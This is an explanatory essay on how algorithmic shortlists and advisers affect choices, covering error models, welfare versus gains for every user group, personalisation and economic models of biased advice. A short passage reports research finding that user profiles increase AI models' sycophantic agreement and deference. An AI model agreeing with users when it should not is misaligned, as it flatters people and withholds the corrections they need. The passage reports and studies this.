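The row on two nearly top items has exceptions. Suppose x1, x2 and x3 are worth 100, 99 and 99 to her. Swapping x2 and x3 helps her, because she loses nothing by getting x3 instead of x2 and she finds x1 more often. Only differences in value matter here, so this is the top-item case with 99 added to the value of every item. Swapping xi and xj harms her when the drop from xi to xj is large compared with the drop from x1 to xi. She can gain even when the swapped items are neighbours in her ranking, as x2 and x3 are here.

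### When mistakes depend on value

In the Plackett–Luce model, mistakes depend on the items' values rather than their places in the ranking. If a list has two items and one is worth g less than the other, the person picks the worse one with probability 1/(e^(g/β) + 1), where β measures how noisy her choices are. She therefore loses g/(e^(g/β) + 1) on average.

| Gap in value, in units of β | Chance of picking the rival | Cost of the rival |
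|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.19 |
| 1 | 27% | 0.27 |
| 1.28 | 22% | 0.28 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.03 |

A rival item does a person the most harm on average when it is about 1.28β worse than the best item. She loses little by picking a rival that is only slightly worse, and she seldom picks one that is much worse.

This explains the conditions that Song and colleagues derive for the model. The swap always harms her if xj is worth at most 1.27β less than her best item. All the gaps are then in the range where she loses more on average from a worse rival, so replacing xi with xj increases her expected loss from mistakes. A noisier person has a larger β, so more swaps meet this condition and she again needs an aligned algorithm.

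Their condition for a gain again requires a much more valuable item. With three items and x3 worthless, it becomes

v1 / v2 ≥ 2 / (1 − e^(−v2/β))

so x1 must be worth more than twice as much as x2. With more items, an additional factor reflects how often the algorithm lists the valuable ones. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. If β is 1 and the items are worth 4, 3 and 0, x2 costs 0.27 as a rival and x3 only 0.07, so the swap helps although x1 is worth just a third more than x2.

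### Changing several places at once

A real algorithm's ranking may differ from a person's in many places, and some differences may help while others harm. Song and colleagues give an example with ten items. One algorithm shares the person's ranking, while the other keeps her top five in order and reverses her bottom five. Depending on how accurate she and the algorithms are, both algorithms, only one, or neither may beat her working alone, so neither algorithm is better in general. The results vary because the bottom five items differ in value. If all five were worthless, then by Theorem 1 the algorithm that reverses them would be better at every level of accuracy.

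In their simulations with four items, the best algorithm depends on how unequal the items' values are. Each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before it, the algorithm lists two items, and both parties have φ = 0.5 (q ≈ 0.61). When the values are nearly equal, the choice of algorithm hardly matters. When they fall off moderately, the aligned algorithm does best. When they fall off steeply, algorithms that put x1 first and rearrange the rest do better than the aligned one.

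How steeply value must fall from one item to the next depends on how much the algorithm rearranges the ranking. Calculating the averages for this set-up shows that an algorithm that only swaps x3 and x4 beats the aligned one once each item is worth less than about 55% of the one before. An algorithm with the ranking x1, x4, x3, x2 beats the aligned one only once that figure is below about 25%. Small differences far down the ranking therefore help in more situations than reversing everything below x1, although the reversal gives the largest gain when only x1 matters.

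Even then the gain is modest compared with the damage from misplacing her favourite.

| Algorithm's ranking of four items | Chance of x1 when only x1 has value |
|---|---|
| x1, x4, x3, x2 | 0.525 |
| x1, x2, x3, x4 (aligned) | 0.491 |
| No algorithm | 0.455 |
| x2, x1, x3, x4 | 0.389 |

She loses three times as much when the algorithm swaps her top two items as she gains when it reverses the other three. The difference is much larger in the version of the simulation that uses the Plackett–Luce model, where the gains from rearranging the lower items stay below 0.01, but she can lose about two-thirds of the value of x1 if the algorithm puts another item first. When the other items are all nearly worthless, an algorithm that puts x1 second barely distinguishes it from the items below and leaves it off about two-thirds of its lists. A designer who is unsure of a user's favourite therefore has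 much more to gain from identifying it than from ordering the other items correctly.

### Shared preferences and unequal accuracy

An algorithm that shares the person's ranking can also fail to help if the two differ too much in accuracy. Donahue and colleagues proved that an aligned pair beats either party alone, but their proof assumes that both are equally accurate. For three items, they also worked out how far the two can differ in accuracy before the pair loses this advantage.

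According to the paper's formulas, a person who finds the best item 90.1% of the time alone does better with an algorithm than either would alone if the algorithm's accuracy is between about 85.2% and 90.8%. A less accurate algorithm removes the best item too often, so she would do better without it. When the algorithm is more accurate than that, she turns too many of its correct answers into wrong ones, and it would do better alone. The range is wider at lower accuracy. For a person who is right 57% of the time, it runs from 51% to 61%.

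The range extends further below the person's accuracy than above it because her accuracy affects the result more. Donahue and colleagues prove that, with three items, a pair always does better if the more accurate party makes the final choice. For example, if the more accurate party has a factor of 1/4 and the other has 1/2, the pair finds the best item 72% of the time when the more accurate party chooses from the list and 65% of the time when that party makes the list. The more accurate party does better alone, at 76%. Simulations with ten items and normally distributed errors in value show the same asymmetry.

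In a plain-language summary of the paper, Kate Donahue points out that algorithms already outperform people in many of the places where people use them, which probably makes complementarity very hard to achieve there. But a highly accurate aligned algorithm still improves a person's choices a great deal, even though she would do better to let it decide.

### When the person follows the algorithm's order

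All these results assume that the person forms her own view of the listed items. In practice, people tend to favour whatever is at the top of a list. Donahue and colleagues model this anchoring with a weight w between 0 and 1. In the Mallows formula, they replace the number of inversions relative to the person's true ranking with a weighted average:

(1 − w) · (inversions relative to her true ranking) + w · (inversions relative to the algorithm's noisy ranking)

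At w = 0 she ignores the algorithm's order, and at w = 1 she takes it as the truth and adds her own noise. Donahue and colleagues prove that at w = 1 the pair finds the best item less often than the algorithm alone, regardless of how accurate either is or how many items the algorithm leaves out. A fully anchored person has no independent knowledge to contribute, so she can only make the algorithm's answer worse. In simulations with five items and intermediate weights, the pair did better than either alone only if the anchoring was weak or the list was short. With strong anchoring, the best list can be a single item.

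Their model covers only shared preferences, but the same formula can be applied to the misaligned algorithm in the three-item example. The table gives the person's chance of finding x1 when both factors are 1/2. Her chance on her own is 0.571.

| Weight w on the algorithm's order | Aligned algorithm | Misaligned algorithm (x1, x3, x2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.599 | 0.626 |
| 0.25 | 0.570 | 0.591 |
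| 0.5 | 0.538 | 0.553 |
| 1 | 0.476 | 0.476 |

With weak anchoring, the misaligned algorithm still helps, but the aligned one loses its small advantage over having no algorithm. At an anchoring weight of one half, both do harm. With full anchoring, the difference between them disappears because the person's mistakes then depend only on the items' positions.

Anchoring also lowers the value of x2 at which the misaligned algorithm becomes worse than the aligned one. Suppose the algorithm makes no errors and always shows its true ranking. If it shows x1 followed by x2, she takes x1 14 times in 21, whatever the weight on anchoring. If it shows x1 followed by x3, she takes x1 16 times in 21 without anchoring, 15 times at a weight of one half and 14 times with full anchoring. The break-even value of x2 therefore falls from 2/7 of the value of x1 to 1/7 and then to zero. The misaligned list helps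 because x3 is easy for her to reject, but with anchoring, ranking x3 second makes it look like a serious alternative.

Song and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person sees the list without any order, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. A designer could approximate this by shuffling the items before showing them. A person who trusts the algorithm's order completely does better to take its first item. In the three-item example, she then gets x1 57% of the time, compared with 48% if she chooses from the list.

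## One algorithm for many people: total welfare or a gain for everyone

The calculations so far concern an algorithm with one user. Most map apps, film services and chatbots serve many people, and an option that one user would choose only by mistake may be another's favourite. The designer then has to decide whose choices the shortlist should improve.

Song and colleagues model this with several types of user. Each type has its own true ranking and makes up a known share of the population. One algorithm, with one ranking and one level of noise, makes shortlists for all of them. The designer can aim for the highest total welfare or for uplift, meaning a gain for every type. These aims often require different lists.

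### Finding the list with the highest total welfare

Total welfare is highest when the algorithm has no noise and always shows the best list. A noisy algorithm shows different lists at different times, so its total welfare is an average over those lists, weighted by how often each appears. That average cannot exceed the total welfare from the best list.

This argument assumes that the algorithm has the right ranking. Suppose it ranks x1 and x2 first, although only 1% of users value either of them. Without noise, it shows those two every time, and the other 99% see nothing they value. Noise helps those users because it sometimes puts another item on the list.

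According to Song and colleagues' Theorem 3, finding the right ranking is NP-hard, even in the top-item case. This means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The proof starts from a problem known to be NP-hard, finding k points in a network, no two of which are linked. Song and colleagues turn each point into an item and a type of user whose favourite is that item. Users easily confuse their favourite with the items linked to it, but hardly ever with the others. If the network contains k points with no links between them, the best shortlist consists of the items for k such points, so a fast way to find the best shortlist would also solve the original problem.

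The proof relies on lists that get longer as the number of items grows. A designer who wants to show three items out of 20 has only 1,140 possible lists and can check them all. Showing eight items out of 70 allows about 9.4 billion lists, and for such cases Song and colleagues use a mixed-integer program, a standard optimisation method in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each item gets a 1 if it is on the list and a 0 if it is not. With two types of user, up to 70 items and lists of up to eight, the slowest case took 40 seconds. With 20 items and up to 720 types, the slowest took 170 seconds. So computing time is a smaller obstacle in practice than the theorem implies.

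### How the best average can hurt a minority

Song and colleagues point out that if 99% of users have one set of preferences and 1% have completely different ones, the algorithm with the highest total welfare follows the 99%. The three-item example shows what the minority can lose. Suppose the majority ranks the items x1, x2, x3 and the minority ranks them x2, x3, x1. Each user values only their favourite, everyone has a factor of 1/2 per inversion, and the algorithm lists two items. The table gives each type's chance of getting its favourite.

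| What the algorithm shows | Majority (99%) | Minority (1%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | 0.571 | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| Always x1 and x3 | 0.762 | 0 | 0.754 |
| Always x1 and x2 | 0.667 | 0.762 | 0.668 |
| x1 and x2 on 80% of occasions, otherwise x1 and x3 | 0.686 | 0.610 | 0.685 |

When the minority makes up less than one-ninth of the population, the list with the highest total welfare leaves out x2 because the majority often mistakes it for x1. The same omission made a misaligned algorithm useful to a single user. But x2 is the minority's favourite, and the list prevents these users from finding it, which they would do 57% of the time without help.

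Both types gain if the algorithm always shows x1 and x2, but average welfare is considerably lower than it could be. Mixing this list with the one the majority prefers reduces that loss. The minority gains as long as x2 appears more than 75% of the time, so the algorithm can show the majority's list the rest of the time.

### When one list can help everyone

People who disagree can sometimes both gain from the same algorithm. Suppose two types of people want x1 and x2 respectively, and each ranks the other's favourite last. If the algorithm always shows x1 and x2, each type chooses between its best and worst items. Its chance of finding its favourite rises from 0.571 to 0.762, because the other type's favourite is easy for it to reject. No two-item list made for either type alone could do better.

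Lemma 8 generalises this for the top-item case. If the list has room for every type's favourite and leaves out at least one other item, showing exactly those favourites makes every user better off, because each keeps her favourite and has fewer items to confuse it with. This list also gives the highest total welfare of any noiseless algorithm that achieves uplift.

When three types of people each want a different item, a list of two can't include all three favourites, and alternating between lists doesn't help enough. The item that appears least often is on at most two-thirds of the lists. Even if the other item on those lists is always the last choice of the type that wants this one, that type picks its favourite with probability at most 2/3 × 0.762 = 0.508, which is below the 0.571 it would have alone. So no policy can make all three types better off, whatever their full rankings are and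 however the algorithm randomises.

For larger problems, even deciding whether any algorithm achieves uplift is NP-hard (Theorem 4). In the proof, each type values two items equally and chooses so well alone that an algorithm can help only if its list nearly always contains at least one of them. Picking k items that include at least one from every pair is another well-known hard problem. Testing a particular algorithm is much easier, because for short lists a computer can quickly work out how each type does with and without it.

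### Randomness as a fairness device

With more items, randomness can achieve uplift where no fixed list can. The proof of Lemma 7 uses three types with different favourites, a list of two, many items, and users so noisy that they choose almost at random when alone. Any fixed list leaves out at least one type's favourite, but an algorithm that ranks the items x1, x2, x3, ... with some noise shows each favourite at least some of the time.

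Suppose there are 20 items and the algorithm's factor is 1/2. The algorithm lists x1 75% of the time, x2 56% and x3 33%. When users see their favourite, they pick it about half the time, so the three types, whose favourites are x1, x2 and x3, end up with theirs about 38%, 28% and 16% of the time. Without the algorithm, each type would pick its favourite about 5% of the time.

Song and colleagues expect that a small amount of noise will often be enough, because when an extra item occasionally appears, the people who want it gain a lot and the others usually ignore it. In the example with the 1% minority, each time x2 replaces x3, a minority user's chance of finding her favourite rises by 0.762 and a majority user's falls by only 0.095.

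How much randomness a type needs depends on how well its members do alone. The share of lists that must include their favourite is their chance of finding it alone, divided by their chance of picking it when it is listed. For the minority in the three-item example, this share is 75%, which is a lot of randomness. Randomizing works better when there are many options. A user with a factor of 0.9 finds her favourite among 100 items only 10% of the time, but she picks it 98% of the time if she sees it beside an item 50 places lower, so just over one list in ten has to include it.

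The kind of randomness also matters. Suppose there are ten items and three equally common types of user with a factor of 1/2, and each type ranks the other two types' favourites last. Alone, a user finds her favourite 50% of the time. If the algorithm draws one of the three possible pairs of favourites at random, each type's chance rises to 66%. Total welfare is the same as with a fixed pair, which would give two types a chance of about 99% and the third no chance. An algorithm with a single ranking and Mallows noise cannot produce this result, because at any noise level at least one of the three favourites appears on no more than about a third of its lists. Raising a chatbot's temperature works like this kind of noise, so a designer who wants to share out places on a list does better to pick at random from a chosen set of lists.

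Song and colleagues suggest adjusting the temperature to the situation, and write that it could be lower where opinions are more diverse. The word "lower" looks like a slip, because their argument for randomness is strongest where users disagree.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study randomness in systems that act for people directly. One of their procedures draws a person at random for each request and decides as she would. Nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences, because her report matters only when she is picked. They show that a single model with random outputs can have the same average effect on everyone's welfare. They also show that, under idealised conditions, the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), already works much like this. RLHF trains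 a model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Under those conditions, if the training data don't identify who made each choice, the model has the same average effect as picking one of those people at random for each request and following her choice.

However, giving everyone a turn doesn't protect everyone from harm. Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers. Random selection left some of them worse off than a coin toss between the two answers would have, as did RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare. They therefore propose maximising total welfare while keeping everyone's welfare above a set floor. In effect, the floor gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. On the chatbot data, it removed the harm, but average welfare fell further as the floor rose. Most of this loss came from protecting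 a small number of people. The strictest floor in this test was the welfare each person would get from a coin toss. Uplift instead sets the floor at what each person achieves alone, which is higher for anyone who chooses better than chance.

Randomness also helps only if the options are acceptable. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person, and trained policies that served the same mix of coffees to everyone. For each of six overlapping groups, such as those based on age or coffee expertise, they divided the welfare from the best mix for that group by the welfare the group got, so a ratio of 1 means the group loses nothing. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.25 and 1.28 under two trained policies and 1.12 when the coffees were chosen entirely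 at random. Compared with random coffees, the trained policies raised average welfare but lowered it for several groups.

A second test used AI-generated ratings of six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Random selection did worst, with a ratio of 1.74 against about 1.35 for the trained policies, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. Hardly anyone wants a false explanation, so variety helps less here than it does with coffee, where tastes differ.

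### What uplift costs

Song and colleagues studied the conflict between total welfare and uplift using a Japanese data set in which about 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They kept five kinds and imagined a restaurant that offers everyone the same three, which gives ten possible menus. Because the data include only one ranking per person, differences in taste can't be separated from mistakes in reporting them. Song and colleagues therefore treated the rankings as true preferences and added Mallows noise to represent mistakes people make when choosing from the menu. The rankings also don't show how much people like each kind, so Song and colleagues assumed values of 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from first place to last.

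They compared three noise-free algorithms: one that maximised total welfare, one that maximised the number of people who gained from the menu, and one that used the most common ranking. The welfare-maximising algorithm helped substantially fewer people than the other two at most levels of accuracy. The most common ranking did fairly well on both measures, but only 126 people (2.5%) held it, and 120 held the next most common, so its success may not carry over to other diners.

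Once people chose accurately beyond a certain level, all three algorithms helped a smaller share of them. A diner who never errs will order her favourite dish if it is available, so limiting the menu cannot help her, and it hurts her if her favourite is left out. A diner who chooses at random gains whenever she likes the three dishes on the menu more, on average, than all five, even if her favourite is missing. One menu for everyone is therefore easiest to justify when people choose badly.

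Another weakness of the algorithm that maximised the number of people who gained was that total welfare rose at first as people became more accurate, but then declined. This is probably because the algorithm ignores the size of each person's gain, so it may produce tiny gains for many people instead of large gains for fewer. Its target also falls short of strict uplift, which requires that no type loses.

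Song and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much requiring strict uplift reduces total welfare. It had six items worth 1, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, and users disagreed only about the order of their top three. When their preferences varied widely, the requirement lowered the highest possible total welfare only slightly. When most users agreed, the maximum fell from 0.989 to 0.954, the largest drop in the simulation.

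A loss of 3.5% seems small, but the group it protects is also small. In the simulation with the largest drop, about 90% of users shared one ranking, and only about one user in 9,000 held the rarest of the six. Strict uplift rules out any list that makes that user worse off, however much everyone else would gain. One way to relax this would be to set the floor for each type slightly below what it achieves alone.

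### Personalisation as the rival solution

Personalisation avoids the conflict by giving each type of user its own list. When three types each want a different item and no common policy can benefit them all, a personalised system could show each user her favourite item alongside her least favourite and raise everyone's chance to 0.762.

An algorithm can achieve uplift without being perfect. By Lemma 6, a user gains from an algorithm that is only as accurate as she is if it puts the items she values in the same places as she does, provided that the list has at least two items and leaves at least one out.

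Song and colleagues nevertheless suggest that users may sometimes want less personalisation, for example by deleting cookies or browsing privately. Their reason is that a personalised algorithm may show a user two items that she easily confuses. This risk applies to algorithms that copy her ranking, but not to personalised ones that allow for her mistakes. A user who turns personalisation off also cannot choose what replaces it. The common list may drop an item that confuses her, but it may equally drop her favourite, which is usually worse for her.

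Personalisation matters most when a system gives a single answer. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and two responses, each worth 1 to a different type and nothing to the other. Any policy that treats all users the same averages 1/2, while one that varies by type can achieve 1. A shortlist could show both responses and let users choose, so the only loss would come from users choosing wrongly. In the coffee study, letting the mix depend on a person's groups reduced the ratio for the worst-served group from 1.28 to 1.08.

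*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that developers have too little data about each user to train a separate model for each person. Instead, they describe each user by a few numbers, estimated from a handful of her choices, and use these to adapt a shared model. This probably works less well for people whose tastes don't resemble anyone else's, whom a common list is also most likely to fail.

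Personalisation can also reproduce a user's mistakes along with her tastes. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) measured sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to agree with users when they shouldn't. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. This is a serious drawback for someone who gains from an adviser mainly because it makes different mistakes. Ben's flat-hunting assistant can search better if it learns that he wants quiet, but it can't warn him that the main road is noisy if it also adopts his belief that the road is quiet.

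The effect depends on the task, however. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested nine models and found that personalisation generally made them more emotionally validating and deferential. But when their role was to give advice, personalisation made them challenge users' assumptions more. This suggests that an assistant can, at least sometimes, adapt to what a user wants without accepting what she believes.

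Gains for every group can still leave some groups far behind. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026), researchers trained separate models for different social groups. Each model matched its group's answers better than before, but the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups widened. A result like this can satisfy uplift, which doesn't require people to gain equally.

Neither measure counts the harm that personalisation can do to society. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for personalisation but concedes that it could trap people in filter bubbles, where they see mainly what confirms their views. It proposes limits on personalisation and explicit requirements for diversity. For shortlists, such a limit might mean reserving a place for an option outside the user's usual choices. This does little harm if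 she can easily reject the option, and it gives her some protection if the system has misjudged her tastes.

### What the designer has to know

Song and colleagues assume that the designer knows every type's true ranking and how common each type is, which they acknowledge is almost certainly false in practice. If some of the unusual rankings in the sushi data are mistakes, a designer who treats them as true preferences will reserve places on the menu for tastes that nobody has.

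A designer also tends to know least about small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examined a training method that aims to help whichever group is worst off, and found that it served a minority less well as the minority's share of the data shrank. Collecting more data helps only if the designer asks the right people. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who uses AI models to predict most users' preferences and has a limited budget for asking users directly. It proves that spending the budget to maximise average accuracy can leave one group badly represented, even when the same budget could have met every group's needs. Giving suitable extra weight to that group solves the problem. In the paper's experiments, a method that gave priority to a chosen group and to people who were poorly represented collected real answers for about 20% of the comparisons.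 Training on AI predictions alone predicted preferences less well than training on real answers alone, and the method closed 75–86% of that gap.

Song and colleagues also assume that all users care equally strongly. Everyone's favourite has the same value, as does everyone's second choice, and so on. They say they need this assumption to keep the problem tractable, but it affects which list has the highest total welfare. In the example with the 1% minority, that list leaves out x2 when finding a favourite matters equally to everyone. If it matters more than about 12 times as much to the minority, perhaps because x2 is the only route without stairs, the best list by that measure includes x2.

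Designers cannot easily find out how strongly people care by asking them to compare options. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) analyse users who value each option between 0 and 1 and choose the better of two more reliably when the gap in value is larger. At one level of reliability, a user chooses the better option 92% of the time when the gap is 0.5 and 99% of the time when it is 1, so users with twice as much at stake make almost the same choices. Gölz and colleagues prove that, at this level of reliability and with one comparison per user, no method of combining the answers can guarantee more than about 40% of the highest possible average welfare, however many users take part. This is a worst case, and real populations may be much easier to serve.

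Uplift avoids part of this problem because it compares each type only with itself. In the top-item case, multiplying a type's values by ten changes total welfare but not whether that type gains. To test for uplift, the designer still has to know how well each type chooses without the algorithm. Data from people who already use the algorithm don't include this, but occasionally showing some users the full set of options would provide it.

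## Economic models in which a biased adviser is worth more

A shortlist can prevent a person's mistakes by removing options. Economists have found two other ways an adviser's differences from her can help, and these work even when he only recommends something or reports what he has found. A recommendation that goes against his known bias carries more information than one that fits it, and an adviser who disagrees with her may investigate harder in the hope of changing her mind.

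"Biased" has more than one meaning in this literature. In some models, the adviser and the person he advises have different preferences. In others, they want the same outcome but start with different beliefs about the facts, and the adviser's belief may be correct.

### Why surprising advice is informative

Suppose Carla must choose between options A and B. B is better with probability 0.3, and she values being right equally in either case. Without advice she picks A and is right 70% of the time. She can consult one of three advisers. Each adviser sometimes says A when B is better and B when A is better, and these two error rates average 25.5% for each adviser.

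| Adviser | Says A when B is better | Says B when A is better | Chance that B is better once he says B | Carla's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards A | 50% | 1% | 96% | 84.3% |
| Neutral | 25.5% | 25.5% | 56% | 74.5% |
| Leans towards B | 1% | 50% | 46% | 70% |

The adviser who leans towards A rightly recommends B in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of all cases and wrongly recommends it in 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.7%. When he recommends B, Carla can therefore be almost sure that B is better. When he recommends A, A is better 82% of the time. She should follow him either way, and she is then right in 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 84.3% of cases. If she follows the neutral adviser, she is right in 0.7 × 0.745 + 0.3 × 0.745 = 74.5% of cases.

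The adviser who leans towards B recommends it rightly in 0.3 × 0.99 = 29.7% of cases and wrongly in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35%, so A is the better choice even when he recommends B. Carla does best to pick A whatever he says, which makes his advice worth nothing to her.

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, applied this reasoning to politics. He showed that a fully rational decision-maker with imperfect advice can have good reason to consult sources that favour what she already favours, even when biased advice is no easier to get and she doesn't value it for its own sake. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, extended the argument to foreign policy. He argued that a leader learns more about a proposal's dangers from a biased adviser's unexpected recommendation than from a neutral adviser's opinion.

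Part of the biased adviser's advantage in Carla's example comes from how the example measures accuracy. A is better more often than B, so an adviser who seldom errs when A is better gives wrong advice less often overall, 15.7% of the time compared with 25.5% for the neutral adviser. His error rates of 50% and 1% also require better evidence than the neutral adviser's 25.5% in each direction. A stricter comparison gives all the advisers the same evidence and varies only how much of it they need before they recommend B. Suppose the evidence is a score with normally distributed noise, and the neutral adviser still errs 25.5% of the time in each direction. An adviser who sees the same scores but starts from Carla's own belief fails to recommend B in 49% of the cases where B is better, and recommends it in 10% of the cases where A is better. With his advice, Carla is right 78.4% of the time, so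 his bias still helps her, but by four percentage points instead of ten.

No other threshold would serve her better. An adviser who can give only a one-word recommendation should say B exactly when his evidence would have convinced Carla, and to do that he needs her starting belief and her stakes. If he could show her the score itself, his lean wouldn't matter. *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) likewise argues that someone predisposed to one action gets little use from an adviser who readily recommends the alternative, and so prefers like-minded advisers when advice is coarse. This is a good argument against insisting on neutral advisers, but it doesn't support choosing advisers whose preferences differ from the person's, because the neutral adviser is the one who differs from Carla.

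Carla's calculation also depends on her being right about the 30%. If B were better half the time, all three advisers would be right 74.5% of the time. Someone who starts out thinking that B is better with probability 0.7 would, by the same calculation, value the adviser who leans towards B at 84.3% and ignore Carla's. *Mutual Admiration Clubs* (Suen, 2008) bases a theory of group formation on this kind of disagreement. People use their own beliefs to judge who is well informed, so they sort themselves into like-minded groups, each of which considers itself better informed than the others.

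People who use such advice correctly can end up disagreeing more. Suppose Carla's adviser says A, and her probability for B falls from 30% to 18%. A neutral adviser is now useless to her, because even if he recommended B, her probability would rise only to 39% and she would still choose A. Suppose the other person's adviser says B, and his probability for B rises from 70% to 82%. Both have reasoned correctly, yet the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 64. If the advisers err independently, this happens about half the time, whichever option is better. Suen adds that when information is costly, the bias can become permanent.

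### Disagreement as a reason to investigate

Unlike Carla's advisers, the adviser in Che and Kartik's *Opinions as Incentives* (2009) has to work to get evidence. In the paper's main model, the adviser and the person being advised have the same preferences but different beliefs.

A decision-maker chooses a number, such as the height of a flood wall, with help from an adviser. Neither knows the best number, and both lose the square of the distance between it and the number chosen. The decision-maker expects the best number to be 0, on a scale chosen for convenience, and the adviser expects it to be μ. Their beliefs are normally distributed with the same variance, and each knows what the other believes. The adviser chooses how hard to look for evidence. He dislikes effort, but more of it makes him more likely to find evidence s, which is the best number plus some noise. He can show the evidence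 or hide it, but he can't fake it, and the decision-maker can't pay him for effort or results.

If she sees the evidence she chooses ρs, where ρ is the weight that the evidence deserves against her earlier belief. The adviser would choose ρs + (1 − ρ)μ. Evidence therefore shrinks their disagreement from μ to (1 − ρ)μ without ending it. If she sees whatever he finds, his gain from finding evidence is

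(reduction in uncertainty) + μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

If μ = 1 and the prior uncertainty and the noise both have a variance of 1, then ρ = 1/2. Without evidence, the adviser expects a loss of 2, one unit from not knowing the best number and one because the decision-maker will choose 0 where he would choose 1. With evidence, he expects a loss of 0.75, of which 0.5 comes from the remaining uncertainty and 0.25 from the remaining disagreement, so he gains 1.25 by finding it. A like-minded adviser would gain only 0.5, from the reduction in uncertainty. Che and Kartik call the other 0.75 the persuasion motive. The adviser thinks that the decision-maker is wrong and that the evidence will probably show it, though she expects it to move him toward her view.

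An adviser who can hide evidence has a further motive to look for it. Suppose she believes he finds evidence half the time. With the numbers above, he hides any evidence between about −2.3 and −0.3, because it would pull her decision down from where he wants it. He reveals evidence below that range because it changes his own mind too. She knows this, so when he reports nothing she suspects bad news and chooses −0.15 instead of 0. This moves her decision further from the one he wants, even when he really has found nothing. Che and Kartik call this effect prejudice, and avoiding it adds at least 0.32 to his gain from finding evidence.

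The decision-maker expects the adviser to hide 37% of what he finds, which is a loss to her. If his effort were fixed, she would do best with a like-minded adviser, who hides nothing. But Che and Kartik prove that when his effort depends on what he stands to gain, some difference of opinion is always better for her than none. When the difference μ is small, her loss from hidden evidence grows with roughly the cube of μ and his motive to persuade her grows with its square, so the motive outweighs the loss at first.

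It is less clear how much the adviser's opinion should differ from that of the person being advised. Che and Kartik point out that people may discount evidence that contradicts what they already think, or take it as a sign that the adviser is incompetent. An adviser with a very different opinion then expects to be ignored and works less, which favours moderate over extreme disagreement. For evidence, Che and Kartik mention a simple regression in which the US Supreme Court's majority opinions tend to be longer when more justices dissent. That fits the theory, but hard cases could produce both long opinions and dissent.

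### When the adviser wants something else

The case for disagreement is weaker when the adviser has different preferences instead of different beliefs. Che and Kartik extend their model to an adviser who shares the decision-maker's belief but always wants the number to be b higher than she does. He doesn't expect evidence to move her decision his way on average. If she sees whatever he finds, he gains 0.5 from finding it, the same as a like-minded adviser, however large b is.

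An adviser who can hide evidence still works harder to avoid the decision-maker's suspicion. But when the preference gap b is small, her gain from his extra work is the same size as her loss from the evidence he hides, so a small gap may not help her. In a numerical example, her welfare falls at first as b grows, and a biased adviser is worth more to her than a like-minded one only once b exceeds about 1.4, roughly twice the standard deviation of the unknown state.

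A preference gap can still be useful alongside a difference in belief. If both point the same way, the adviser is a zealot, who expects the evidence to support what he already wants. With a belief difference of μ = 1, a preference gap of b = 0.5 raises his gain from evidence that the decision-maker is sure to see from 1.25, its value when b = 0, to 1.75. If b is −0.5, the two point in opposite directions, which makes him a sceptic, and his gain falls to 0.75.

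Once the evidence is in, the sceptic's belief pulls him half a unit above her decision and his preference pulls him half a unit below it, so he wants exactly what she will choose and hides nothing. His incentive to make an effort is 0.75, which is still more than the 0.5 for a like-minded adviser. Che and Kartik show that a decision-maker with a wide enough choice of advisers could use such offsetting differences to get both more effort and full honesty. However, someone whose preferences and beliefs cancel so exactly may be hard to find.

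### A minister who is less sure than the president

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) also starts with shared preferences and different beliefs, but its decision-maker delegates the decision. In the opening example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies, L and R. One of them is right, and both people get 1 if the minister chooses it and 0 if he doesn't. Say the president thinks R is right with probability 0.7. The minister can find out for certain which policy is right, at a cost that only he bears.

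A minister who shares the president's belief expects to be right 70% of the time if he picks R without investigating, so finding out which option is correct is worth 0.3 to him. It is worth 0.5 to a minister who considers L and R equally likely. If finding out costs 0.4, the like-minded minister picks R without investigating, while the undecided minister investigates and chooses correctly. In this version, no appointment is better for the president than the undecided minister.

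That changes in the main model, where the minister also chooses what to learn about. His cost of learning is proportional to the uncertainty he removes, measured by entropy, and he concentrates on the policy he thinks is probably right. The table shows the outcomes when the cost of removing one natural unit of entropy equals the value of a right policy.

| Minister's probability for R | Chooses R when R is right | Chooses L when L is right | President's estimate of his success |
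|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (same as hers) | 97% | 16% | 73.1% |
| 60% | 87% | 52% | 76.7% |
| 50% | 73% | 73% | 73.1% |
| 40% | 52% | 87% | 62.5% |

The like-minded minister hardly ever notices that L is right. The undecided one looks into both policies equally, although she thinks R is more likely to be the right one, and in her eyes he does no better than the like-minded one. A minister at 40% is worse than none, because picking R blindly would succeed 70% of the time. The best is in between. If the president's probability for R is m, Ilinov and colleagues prove that the best minister's is

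√m / (√m + √(1 − m))

which is about 0.6 when m is 0.7. He leans the same way as she does, but less strongly.

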